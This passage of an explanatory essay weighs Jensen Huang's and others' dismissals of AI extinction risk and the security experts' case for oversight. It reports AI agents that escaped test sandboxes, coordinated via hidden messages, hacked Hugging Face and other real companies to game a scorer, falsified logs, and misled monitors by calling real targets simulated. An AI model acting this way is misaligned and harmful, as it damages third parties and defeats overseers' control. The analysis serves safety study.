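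In that one respect Huang's position is stricter than Amodei's, because Amodei's version of pacing does not involve halting anything. But Huang makes alignment sound easier than Marks and Pachocki think it is. Although an engineer can tell a model that an action is off limits, Marks and Pachocki worry that training does not reliably make the model obey in situations it has never encountered.

### Fei-Fei Li's different complaint

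Fei-Fei Li is the computer scientist behind ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs that helped start the current era of AI. She criticised extinction talk in an interview for the Bloomberg programme The Circuit. IT之家's *李飞飞：身为科技从业者，应把AI能带来什么好处讲得更清楚* (2026) dates Bloomberg's report to 19 August, almost three weeks before Coxon resigned, so she was not answering him.

*AI越来越强，人却越来越怕* (小小, 2026) contains much of the conversation in Chinese. Li named no company but objected to Silicon Valley's extreme stories about human extinction and machines ruling people. She thought such stories distracted from real policy work. She also considered it dangerous for anyone to believe they knew better than everyone else what was best for humanity.

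Li said that AI gives people dignity and agency when it helps them do something they could not do before, and that they lose both when it is about to replace them at work. She did not attribute the public's unease to ignorance, and she blamed scientists, including herself, for communicating poorly. In 凤凰网's *AI教母”李飞飞罕见发声* (2026), she warned that everyone will suffer if the United States cannot show the world a positive path for AI.

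Li and Huang both fear an American backlash. But Huang mostly wants the predictions to stop so that the industry can get on with building, while Li wants scientific evidence to guide the governance of AI and more people to help decide its future. Her position is closer to Coxon's than it may seem, since he also objected to a few private companies deciding for everyone. Li gave no probability of extinction. She also gave no evidence that the subject of extinction had displaced other policy work, which is the part of the distraction argument that Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could not test.

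She does not seem to have commented publicly on Coxon, and her later statements concern other subjects. In a podcast interview published on 11 October, she asked people to stop saying that AI will "replace" humans and to think of it as enhancing them, though she added that this was at least her hope for AI. 凤凰网's *AMD李飞飞首次发声* (2026) notes that she recorded the interview before the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy her company, World Labs, for $8.2 billion in shares. *'Godmother of AI' once said weaponizing AI went against her principles* (Gioino, 2026) reports that she discussed AI in warfare in late November, as AMD's chief scientist.

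### The premises

Huang's remarks add up to an argument with four premises.

1. Predictions that AI will cause extinction have no scientific basis.
2. People who predict disasters from AI have a poor record.
3. Their predictions put people off studying AI, investing in it and using it, which weakens the United States against China.
4. Existing law can deal with the dangers that are real.

If all four premises are true, public warnings of extinction do damage and achieve nothing useful. Li shares the worry behind the third premise, but she does not rely on the second, and her call for more people to help govern AI fits poorly with the fourth.

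### Whether zero is better grounded than 10 percent

Huang is right that 10 percent is not a scientific measurement. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he told Klein, as Scribner reports. But zero is also an estimate, and Huang has no more data to support it than Hubinger has for 10 percent. As Dina observes, putting the chance at zero is a claim about the world, and a much stronger one than calling a prediction ungrounded, which is a claim about the evidence.

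Taken literally, a probability of zero has a peculiar property. People who learn something new should update their beliefs by Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × how much likelier the evidence is if the feared event is coming

Suppose investigators catch a model secretly copying itself to outside computers, and this is 20 times likelier in a world heading for catastrophe than in a safe one. Someone who thought catastrophe had a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, should move to odds of 20 to 9, or about 69 percent. Someone who started at one in a thousand should move to about 2 percent. Someone who started at zero would stay there whatever investigators found, because multiplying zero odds by any number gives zero.

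Huang probably did not mean it that way. In December he had called a takeover "extremely unlikely", which does not rule one out. TechSpot reports that he has also said that nobody really knows how AI will affect people's lives, and that he gave no direct answer when an interviewer asked him about Elon Musk's estimate of 20 percent.

Huang's "0%" is much easier to defend if it means any risk that rounds down to zero, which covers everything below half a percent. The superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent for extinction by 2100 also rounds to zero, and Huang was talking only about the risk by 2030. On this reading, his answer would barely contradict Hubinger's. Someone who accepts Hubinger's 10 percent estimate but expects the danger to double every year would put the risk over the first four years at only about 0.15 percent. So Huang has a reasonable case against Coxon's deadline, but it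 hardly applies to the years after 2030, when most of the risk in Hubinger's estimate probably falls.

### The record of past predictions

"Their track record is literally horrible," Huang told Klein about people who predict doom. *黄仁勋为什么对“AI末日论”如此鄙夷* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that he had listed examples at the All-In Summit that he said had all turned out to be wrong. These were predictions that AI would replace radiologists within five years, write 90 percent of code within three to 12 months, and eliminate half of entry-level jobs within six to nine months, and claims that GPT-2 and Llama 3, two earlier language models, were too dangerous to release.

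Geoffrey Hinton's radiology forecast turned out badly. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists immediately, because deep learning would certainly outperform them within five years. He compared the profession to a cartoon coyote that has run off the cliff but hasn't looked down. In 2025, according to 虎嗅网, American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology and filled nearly all of them. Radiologists earned $571,000 on average, 9 percent more than the year before. In March 2026 there were about 4,333 vacancies, which took an average of 130 days to fill.

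Hinton predicted how well software would read images and drew a conclusion about employment from that. To do so, he also had to assume that reading images is more or less the whole job and that demand for it would stay the same. But the number of scans rose by 31 percent between early 2018 and early 2024.

The forecast about AI writing code has been much more accurate than Huang allows. In the best-known version, from March 2025, Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. That had not happened across the software industry by autumn 2025, but by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading labs. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code, although about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. AI can therefore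 write nearly all the code without doing nearly all of a programmer's work. Amodei's forecast was too early, but people who dismissed it as science fiction in 2025 were further from the truth.

The other items on the list are weaker. If Huang meant Amodei's well-known May 2025 forecast about entry-level office jobs, its period of one to five years does not end until 2030. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for most of 2019 as a precaution against misuse, and the lack of a disaster after its release does not show that waiting was foolish.

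A list of only failed predictions can make anybody look bad. A fair count would include warnings that came true, such as the long-standing warning that AI agents might break out of test environments, which OpenAI's did. It would also include optimists' predictions. TweakTown's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang tells Joe Rogan an 'AI doomsday is never...'* reports that Huang expects AI to produce 90 percent of the world's knowledge within a few years, which is at least as bold as anything on his list.

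Neither Coxon nor Hubinger made any of the forecasts Huang mentioned, and none of the forecasts was about extinction. Still, the forecasters all expected a new ability to transform the world almost as soon as it appeared, and the change took longer. That is a good reason to doubt claims that extinction could come before 2030, but it is weak evidence against powerful AI being dangerous when it arrives.

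虎嗅网 adds an argument about incentives. When a prophecy turns out to be wrong, the people who believed it suffer the consequences, not the person who made it. Huang, by contrast, has to turn his view of the future into orders for factory capacity and memory chips, and loses money if he is wrong. That incentive is an advantage in forecasting next year's chip demand, but it gives him no special insight into extinction, because a chipmaker's accounts would look equally healthy right up to the event. Reassurance can also be mistaken, and other people would again suffer most of the harm.

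### Whether fear is driving students away

Huang told Klein that alarming talk could scare young people out of going to college, because they would expect AI to eliminate their job prospects. This claim can be partly tested against the autumn 2026 enrolment figures, which the National Student Clearinghouse released on 29 October and Business Standard reported in *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs*.

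Overall undergraduate enrolment rose slightly, but the number of undergraduates in computer and information science fell by more than 12 percent. The fall over two years was 18 percent, which implies a fall of 6 or 7 percent in the first year (0.82 / 0.88 ≈ 0.93). The decline therefore began long before Coxon resigned, and most students had chosen their courses for this autumn before he posted anything. Graduate enrolment in the field fell 27 percent over the two years, though many graduate students come from abroad and visa policy may explain part of that.

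Press coverage blames the enrolment figures on AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs. That fear differs from Coxon's fear of extinction, which would give students no obvious reason to prefer nursing to computer science. Huang tends to treat the two predictions as one, as he did in July when he called both nonsense, but the enrolment figures are evidence only about the one on jobs. They also don't show that the fear of job losses is mistaken. If entry-level jobs really are disappearing, students who choose another subject have made a sensible decision.

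Radiology is the better example of a forecast that may have misled students. 虎嗅网 argues that Hinton's remark, together with an editorial in the New England Journal of Medicine, persuaded medical students to choose other specialties and so helped create today's shortage. But its own figures point to other causes. The share of American medical graduates applying for radiology was between 5 and 7 percent from 1991 to the early 2000s and had already dropped to 3.8 percent in 2015, the year before Hinton spoke. A 1997 law also froze the number of training places, and Congress did not loosen it until 2021. When nearly every place is full, as in 2025, more applicants would not produce more radiologists. Hinton's forecast did not start the shortage, though it may have made it worse in the years just after 2016.

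### Investment, public opinion and China

There is even less evidence that fear has left AI short of money. 虎嗅网 puts venture investment in AI companies at $400 billion over the six months before the summit. Nvidia's shares did fall by 3.4 percent on 14 September, which The Straits Times attributes to investors' worries about a slowdown in spending. Amodei had proposed a slowdown two days earlier, and Altman and Musk had endorsed it. If the warnings prompted that proposal, the fall counts as harm they did, but it was only one day's trading.

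In January Huang had claimed that pessimism discourages investment in safer AI. He may be right about some investors, but fear has also drawn people into safety work, including Timothy Gowers.

Huang also told Klein that alarmism was eroding local support for the industry. Americans have become uneasy about AI, and 凤凰网 cites a Pew Research Center survey in which half were more concerned than excited about it in daily life. But it says the local campaigns against data centres are mainly about their water and electricity use. Amodei, whose own warnings are among those that critics blame, denied in August that such warnings were the main cause of public fear. According to 小小, he thought the industry deserved more criticism for failing to deliver the great benefits it had promised. Amodei has an interest in saying so, and no one seems to have measured how much each cause contributes.

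The argument about China also assumes that public fear will slow American AI and that China will carry on regardless. Li observes that people in many Asian countries feel more positive about AI than Americans do, which makes the second assumption plausible. Trump treats the race as decisive, writing on 19 September that "Whoever wins AI, WINS" and promising not to stifle its growth. But if Coxon is right about superintelligence, winning would not make Americans safe, because they could not control what they had built. The argument about China therefore cannot show that the warnings are harmful unless Huang's first premise is true.

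Whether the warnings are worth their cost depends on how large the risk of extinction is and how much they reduce it. Suppose that alarm costs the United States $300 billion in lost output, about 1 percent of a year's production. American agencies that weigh the cost of safety rules value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so by that measure the loss of 340 million Americans would come to about $4,400 trillion. If the warnings removed one hundredth of the risk, they would be worth their cost at any risk above about 0.7 percent. On these invented inputs, Hubinger's estimate of the risk is high enough to justify speaking out, but a typical superforecaster's is not. If the warnings don't change how companies behave, they have a cost and no benefit, even if the risk is 10 percent. Huang would then be right about them, though he doesn't give this reason.

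### Whether existing law is enough

Huang thinks governments should enforce existing laws on AI companies before writing new ones. At Salesforce's Dreamforce conference in the week of the All-In Summit, he opposed AI-specific laws and called safety each company's own engineering responsibility, according to IANS's *AI poses ‘zero' pc risk of world’s end by 2030* (2026). He told CBS to "read between the lines" of the labs' proposals: "They're asking to be relieved of the laws we do have." Trump has also said existing criminal and civil law can handle concerns about AI.

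He has a point about agreements between rivals to slow down, which could break antitrust law. He told Klein it was new to him for chief executives to want exemptions from antitrust and product liability law so they could slow down. The point doesn't apply to Coxon, because he suggested a temporary ban on improving models, which would mean more law.

Liability law works mainly by making companies pay for harm after they have caused it, which deters further harm. This works for faulty brakes, but it works much less well for a very large disaster, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth, and it doesn't work at all for extinction. Huang's advice not to ship unsafe products also doesn't cover the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test. He proposed dealing with that kind of failure by shutting down labs that can't contain their experiments, but someone would need the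 authority to inspect and close them. The nonprofits' November lawsuit relies on an existing California statute, so it will test whether current law can do what Huang wants.

His support for auditors raises a similar difficulty. At the All-In Summit he compared safety evaluation to financial auditing. He argued that an auditor does not need to understand a business better than its finance chief, but must be independent and ask the right questions, and that there should be several auditing bodies to make undue influence harder. He also thought that only the frontier labs had enough computing power to cause serious trouble, which would leave few companies to audit. The proposal is sensible, but American public companies submit to financial audits because securities law requires it, so the comparison is an argument for a new legal duty.

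### Nvidia's interest

The obvious objection to Huang's argument is that he profits from the growth he defends. As Axios points out, the faster AI expands and the fewer restrictions governments place on it, the more chips he can sell. Nvidia supplies both OpenAI and Anthropic and invests in some of its own customers. At the Goldman Sachs conference, Huang joked about the returns: "We put in one, and a hundred comes back in."

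Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that nobody can ignore that Huang is "talking his own book", an investor's phrase for promoting what one already owns. But Gordon also believes that Huang is "genuinely a techno-optimist" and that his views are not merely self-serving. The timing is consistent with this, because Huang was dismissing doomsday stories well before Coxon's posts threatened share prices. However, Huang was already selling chips then, so he had a financial interest in dismissing those stories too.

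Huang did not extend the same courtesy to the industry leaders he accused of "ulterior reasons". Amodei's fears were on record years before Anthropic existed, and slowing down would probably cost his company money. If Huang can be sincere despite his financial interest, so can Amodei. Gordon himself criticized the content of Huang's argument, and thought Huang would be more credible if he spent more time acknowledging people's fears and "specifically addressing why we should be less fearful".

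## The security experts' case for oversight based on recorded incidents

Huang regards the summer's break-ins as engineering problems, and some computer security experts largely agree. They see the events as a faster version of attacks their profession has fought for decades. But they want closer oversight, while Huang would leave safety mostly to each company.

Peter Hall reported the security experts' argument in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, published in Scientific American three days after Coxon resigned. "The current incidents that we've had have generally been security incidents," said Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the cybersecurity company Trail of Bits. He would not predict the future, and he admitted that alignment looks much harder than his own work. But if the immediate risk is agents touching systems they shouldn't, he thought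 better security practice might be the more attainable place to start.

Dinaburg therefore does not reject any of Coxon's claims outright, including the claim about extinction, but he disagrees about what the summer's events are evidence of. Coxon told Wired that incidents such as the Hugging Face breach had helped prompt him to speak out, though he stressed that the problem was broader.

Nidhi Aggarwal, chief product officer at the security company HackerOne, is less reassuring. Companies built their defences against human attackers, who need to sleep. She asked Hall to imagine 10,000 agents working out how to cooperate, and said that a sufficiently smart and motivated collective "will figure out a way".

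A rough calculation supports her. If each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through a defence, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 50 percent with 700 agents trying independently, and almost 100 percent with 10,000. Copies of the same model tend to fail in the same ways, which lowers those figures, but the first to succeed can share its method with the others.

Rob T. Lee, who writes about AI and cybersecurity, took a similar position to Dinaburg's in *Secure What Is Already Here* (Lee, 2026). He wanted the doom scenarios investigated and more work done to secure existing systems. He suggested testing whether people believe figures like 10 percent by asking who is cashing out their retirement savings. This is a poor test, because someone who expects a 10 percent chance of extinction still has a 90 percent chance of needing the money. Lee also complained that nobody represented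 cybersecurity and incident response when Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra briefed senators on the dangers of AI on 16 September. But Cotra had spent part of the summer inside OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and it had switched off the safeguards that stop its public models from hacking. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software.

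Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. A smaller version of Aggarwal's coordinated collective had therefore already existed when she described it.

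The agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the server's software and compromised parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI writes in its technical report that they copied four private code repositories and obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data. They also broke into OpenAI's research systems and used a few accounts at other companies. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* adds that Hugging Face found no sign of changes to its public models or datasets.

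The models were cheating on the test, though the investigators disagree slightly about the motive. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models wanted the test's solutions. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR also found that some agents recognised the attack as outside their assigned task and joined in anyway, which is hard to reconcile with LeCun's view that they were doing what their operators had asked.

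OpenAI had several chances to intervene before it understood what was happening.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | In early July, the leaders responsible for incidents still did not grasp the significance of the messages |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to unusual network activity by agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
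| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the internal server | Staff took the server offline and blocked the known routes; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a breach by an unknown attacker | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its own data |
| 19 and 20 July | A new alert led staff to stolen Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

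The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised that its models were responsible. OpenAI concluded that the breach was an outlier that arose mainly from impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages from other agents that drew models away from their goals. Its report has separate chapters on the lessons for security and for alignment.

### Anthropic's four incidents

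OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It began two days later with 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found three incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes them. In each, the company had told the model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. It had also told the model that it had no internet access, but a mistake in setting up an outside partner's test environment had given it access.

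- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, and 15 real systems ran it before the public library that hosted it took it down. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
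- An internal research model broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic found a fourth incident in August. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January after it could not abandon its task. The company then widened its search far beyond its hacking tests, to about 481 million transcripts, and found no other case as serious.

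### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic judged the problem "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. (A harness is the software around a model that lets it act.) It reasoned that the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise and attacked them. The company also took some comfort that its newest model, unlike the others, had stopped by itself.

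Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, blamed both operational security and the models' behaviour. By the week of Coxon's resignation, the company was stressing the behaviour, in which it identified two alignment failures. One was biased reasoning, because the models interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue. The other was recklessness, because they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

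The explanation changed because Anthropic had stopped relying on what the models wrote about themselves. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Researchers restarted it from various points in the record and edited the evidence to make the simulation less believable. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, without the task history. Those copies were much more likely to identify the system as real.

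The research model's decision to stop attacking, which seemed encouraging in July, may have been luck. When Anthropic used the same method and restarted that model from earlier points, it usually kept attacking. Opus 4.7's fault was different, as it correctly recognised a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack it. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

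Anthropic also found that one of its own decisions probably contributed. While training Mythos 5, it compared versions with and without exercises in accepting failure and respecting limits. Employees found the version without them much more usable, and the company released it. Anthropic now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake. A firewall would not have corrected that decision. The decision is some evidence for Coxon's view that companies under pressure cut corners, although Anthropic says it had little evidence at the time that the exercises worked.

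None of this makes the July explanation false. If a burglar walks through a door that someone forgot to lock, both the open door and the burglar caused the burglary, and removing either would have prevented it. For a test like Anthropic's:

chance of a break-in = chance that containment fails × chance that the model then attacks

Suppose one test environment in 100 has an open connection by mistake. In Anthropic's later simulation of such a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models misbehaved about 30 percent of the time. Replacing Mythos 5 with either newer model would cut the expected number of break-ins from 8 to 3 per 1,000 runs. Checking the environments more carefully, so that only one in 1,000 has an open connection, would cut the number from 8 to 0.8. On these numbers, Dinaburg is right that security is the better place to start.

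The calculation works less well for the Hugging Face breach, because the agents there created the gap in containment themselves. A more capable and persistent model makes both a containment failure and an attack more likely, so the two problems can no longer be handled separately. Melanie Mitchell's description of an internet route accidentally left open fits Anthropic's incidents much better than OpenAI's.

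### What oversight would have changed

In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, divides oversight into three activities: auditing models before release, monitoring them in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. In practice, oversight consists of a handful of measures, and the summer's incidents show roughly what each could have done.

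**Isolated test environments.** Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. OpenAI did try to cut its environment off, but its agents broke out. Stopping them would have taken a second, independent barrier, and OpenAI has since added more. Isolation also makes tests less realistic. In August AISI reported an incident from a test in which it had deliberately given agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the agents took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work around the start of October. Commercial agents are also hard to isolate, because they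 need access to real systems to do much useful work.

Under the principle of limited permissions, a program, like an employee, should be able to reach only what its job requires. *I'm Sorry Dave (2025)* proposes dealing with "AI insiders" by borrowing from personnel security, which protects organisations against their own staff. A company can restrict a model without first solving alignment, just as it can require two signatures on a large payment without deciding which employees are dishonest.

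Many of OpenAI's test runs shared one login for the internal server, and in May the agents began using it to exchange messages. Separate logins would have made this harder. But after OpenAI withdrew the shared login from new runs in early July, within days agents found another way to leave messages. In Anthropic's tests, the instructions put no systems off limits. The company now asks its partners to tell models "You should not access the internet" instead of that they have no access. The new wording would probably have helped with Opus 4.7, which responded to clues about authorisation, but Mythos 5 might have reasoned its way around it.

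Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events after the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Anthropic learned of all four of its incidents from stored transcripts, and two of the companies its models had attacked had not noticed the attacks.

Before July, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts. The first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read 5,000 of those transcripts, chosen at random, would have had about an 81 percent chance of missing all six. Nobody read the log of the January incident for seven months, which is too late to stop an attack.

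Live monitoring can catch this kind of behaviour if the monitor works, and Anthropic reports that its new live monitors do so reliably. But a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of them. The logs may also be unreliable. METR found small falsifications by the agents in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated.

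An outside audit after the fact would not have prevented either company's incidents, but it did improve the record. While gathering material for METR, Anthropic came across the missing transcripts that contained its fourth incident.

METR's investigation of OpenAI also shows how weak a voluntary audit can be. The investigators had six days on the premises and looked mostly at a single week in July. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, though they say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions without saying so. They had so much to read that they delegated much of it to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. They also admit that, when making judgement calls, they kept in mind that a difficult experience might discourage companies from inviting investigators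 again. They stand by their findings, but an auditor with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

Incident reporting has the clearest record of success, because OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find three incidents within three days. If OpenAI had reported in May that its agents were getting onto the internet without permission, Anthropic might have searched its records weeks earlier. Better internal reporting might also have helped OpenAI, since the people who saw the warning signs were not always the ones who could have acted on them.

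Voluntary reports vary greatly in quality. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted the 23-page report from Hugging Face, the victim, with the brief update OpenAI had given by late July. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI published 37 pages a month later, alongside 91 pages from METR and Redwood.

Public incident registers depend on such reports and can repeat their mistakes. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) dates the Anthropic incidents to between April and July, attributes them to misconfigured test environments, and mentions a temporary halt in AI training. Within ten days of the entry's date, 1 September, Anthropic had disclosed the January incident and put much more of the blame on its models. The halt covered only the riskier parts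 of its reinforcement learning.

### The open letter on cyberdefence

HackerOne and Trail of Bits had signed an open letter that OpenAI released on 27 August, the day after its technical report. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported more than 100 signatories, and SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge* reported nearly 130. According to TechInformed, the letter later had more than 150 signatories, including Hugging Face.

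In OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, the signatories write that attacks using AI will become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months, and that defenders have a limited window to prepare. They address four groups:

- Every organisation should treat cyberdefence as an immediate priority for its leaders and fix its most dangerous weaknesses first.
- Security and technology companies should test defences continuously against the best AI and help hospitals, water utilities and similar services to use AI-powered tools.
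- Governments should share intelligence about threats, fund the defence of essential services and "impose costs on attackers".
- Frontier AI companies should give defenders access to their models, significant funding and practical help.

The letter is good evidence that security companies take the near-term danger seriously, but it is mostly about defending against attackers who use AI. It contains little about supervising the companies that build the models, beyond a request that they make agents' identities traceable and share good practice in monitoring. It sets no deadlines or sums of money, and it does not call for outside audits, compulsory incident reports or slower development. Many signatories sell AI or security products, and the letter recommends using more of both. The advice may still be right, but the signatories gave up very little by endorsing it.

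### How much past incidents can show

Arguments based on recorded incidents have a major advantage because other people can check them. Anthropic said in July that its incidents were mainly operational failures, and within six weeks its own experiments had shown that this explanation was incomplete. No experiment could correct Hubinger's 10 percent estimate in the same way. People can also agree that test environments should be secure without agreeing on a p(doom), because an unauthorised attack on a stranger's computer is harmful even if nothing worse follows.

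The approach is less useful for predicting catastrophes. Small failures are little help in estimating how often a very large one will happen, because that depends on how quickly incidents become rarer as they become more severe. The table compares two hypothetical cases, one where incidents at least ten times as severe are ten times as rare and one where they are 100 times as rare.

| Severity compared with the mildest incident | Chance per incident, first possibility | Chance per incident, second possibility |
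|---|---|---|
| At least 10 times | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| At least 1,000 times | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| At least 1 million times | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 trillion |

Suppose that investigators have recorded six incidents, all less than ten times as severe as the mildest. The chance of such a record is 53 percent under the first possibility (0.9⁶) and 94 percent under the second (0.99⁶), so it favours the second by a factor of only 1.8. Yet the worst events would be a million times more frequent under the first possibility than under the second. Even this comparison assumes that a catastrophe would be a larger version of the same kind of failure, which both Coxon's critics and his supporters have reason to doubt.

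Some incidents also go unrecorded. Anthropic's first search missed one of its four incidents. Its wider search relied on Claude to review transcripts flagged by an initial scan, and Claude could have overlooked something if another model's excuses persuaded it. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. If that continues, a fall in recorded incidents would not show whether models were behaving better or had become harder to catch.

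Companies also tend to prepare for the kinds of failure they have already had. Anthropic's pre-release tests now cover the situations that went wrong in its four incidents, but they did not cover them beforehand, and the company expects that other gaps remain. Aviation became safe partly because investigators learned from every crash. Nobody would be left to investigate a loss of control that killed everyone, so the measures to prevent it have to work without lessons from an earlier case.

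The incidents are mixed evidence for Coxon's fear. OpenAI's agents pursued something their developers had not intended, coordinated with one another, gained access to other people's computers and tried to falsify the record of what they had done. These are small-scale versions of the second, third and fourth steps in the extinction story, but the agents were trying to pass a test. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the assigned task, tried to evade oversight or coordinated with other agents, though it still called the incidents "valuable warning shots". Newport would add that all these agents came from the narrow class he wants companies to stop building. An agent caught hiding its actions to pursue something unrelated to any task would be much stronger evidence for Coxon than any of the summer's incidents.

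## The argument that the profit motive is the real misalignment

Nick Couldry, an emeritus professor of media and social theory at the London School of Economics, believes the warning and blames capitalism for the danger it describes. He made this argument in *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (Jacobin, 12 November 2026). Security experts had asked how to keep AI agents out of other people's computers, while Couldry asks why companies keep building systems that their own researchers are losing the ability to check.

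### From Pachocki's essay to capitalism

Couldry starts with the September resignations of Coxon and David Robinson, OpenAI's safety officer. He writes that both men had stopped believing their companies took the danger to human survival seriously. That doesn't quite fit Coxon, who thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes and were gambling anyway.

Couldry cites two fears from Jakub Pachocki's essay to show that the fears rest on careful argument. The first is recursive self-improvement. The second is that OpenAI can rely less and less on a model's written reasoning to judge its values, which Couldry thinks may be more alarming because it concerns models that already exist. He concludes that OpenAI has built a machine smart enough to undermine belief in anything it tells people. He writes that this would be reason enough, "in any reasonable world", to stop current development as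 well as the rush to self-improvement. Coxon had suggested only that a temporary ban might be necessary.

Pachocki did not call for a halt because, he wrote, recursive self-improvement "is the only way to remain at the AI frontier". Couldry treats this reasoning as the symptom of a disease, capitalism. He claims that when people develop very powerful computation almost entirely for economic ends, it will inevitably conflict with human life, including its continued existence. He counts corporate profit, competition between national economies, and efficiency for its own sake as economic ends.

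This is a selective reading of Pachocki, whose strongest reason for continuing was defence. But his caveat that speeding up may not be the right collective choice supports Couldry's argument. A company that doubts everyone should be going this fast, but keeps going because the others do, looks a lot like a prisoner of competition.

Couldry mentions that OpenAI withheld its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which it had planned to release, about three weeks after Pachocki's essay. This is awkward for his argument, but he doubts that such restraint would survive greater pressure, for example on the eve of Anthropic's stock-market listing. By 17 November the testing firm Artificial Analysis was ranking a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). A profit-seeking company can evidently give up some revenue for several weeks, but this falls well short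 of the halt Couldry wants.

### What he means by "predatory"

Couldry calls loss of control only the most dramatic way that commercial AI is coming to prey on human life. He lists three more, beginning with the "data grab", in which companies take almost everything that people have written, drawn or recorded and train models on it. *Data Grab* (Mejias and Couldry, 2024) compares this to colonialism. Technology companies have users click "Accept" on terms that few of them read, much as colonisers had native peoples sign contracts they did not understand. *AI's Colonial Reckoning* (Couldry and Mejias, 2026) adds the land and natural resources that AI infrastructure consumes.

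The historian Quinn Slobodian has objected that colonialism is at most a loose metaphor here, and that the metaphor distracts from an industry doing what capitalism has always done. Couldry and Mejias answer that capitalism still orders the world, and that they are tracing the colonial history that led to its present stage. Couldry's argument about misalignment doesn't depend on who is right, since both sides blame the pursuit of profit.

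Couldry's other recent work is mostly about how AI affects thinking. Bruns (2025), in *Fighting the Colonial Extractivism of Artificial Intelligence*, took notes on a keynote in which he described a corporate capture of the human mind. When people use a chatbot, the way they ask questions and revise their ideas becomes further training data. Employers start to treat AI use as a core skill, workers have to correct its substandard output, and people may lose abilities they no longer practise. *Predatory AI* (Couldry, 2026), a book that Polity Press scheduled for 26 November, examines these effects in workplaces, schools and the arts. A model can cause this kind of harm without misbehaving, simply by being useful enough that people come to depend on it.

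The book's remedy is a new "social contract" with AI that puts social, community and planetary values first. In the keynote, Couldry doubted that governments could enforce it alone. The European Union, India and Brazil were trying to regulate AI, but American tariffs limited what they could do. He called for consumers, citizens and businesses to challenge the technology companies as well, and gave teachers and researchers particular responsibilities. He has also proposed that countries and local communities negotiate their own terms for data and infrastructure. These remedies are slow, so they suit the gradual loss of skills much better than a training run that might go wrong next year.

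### Two meanings of misalignment

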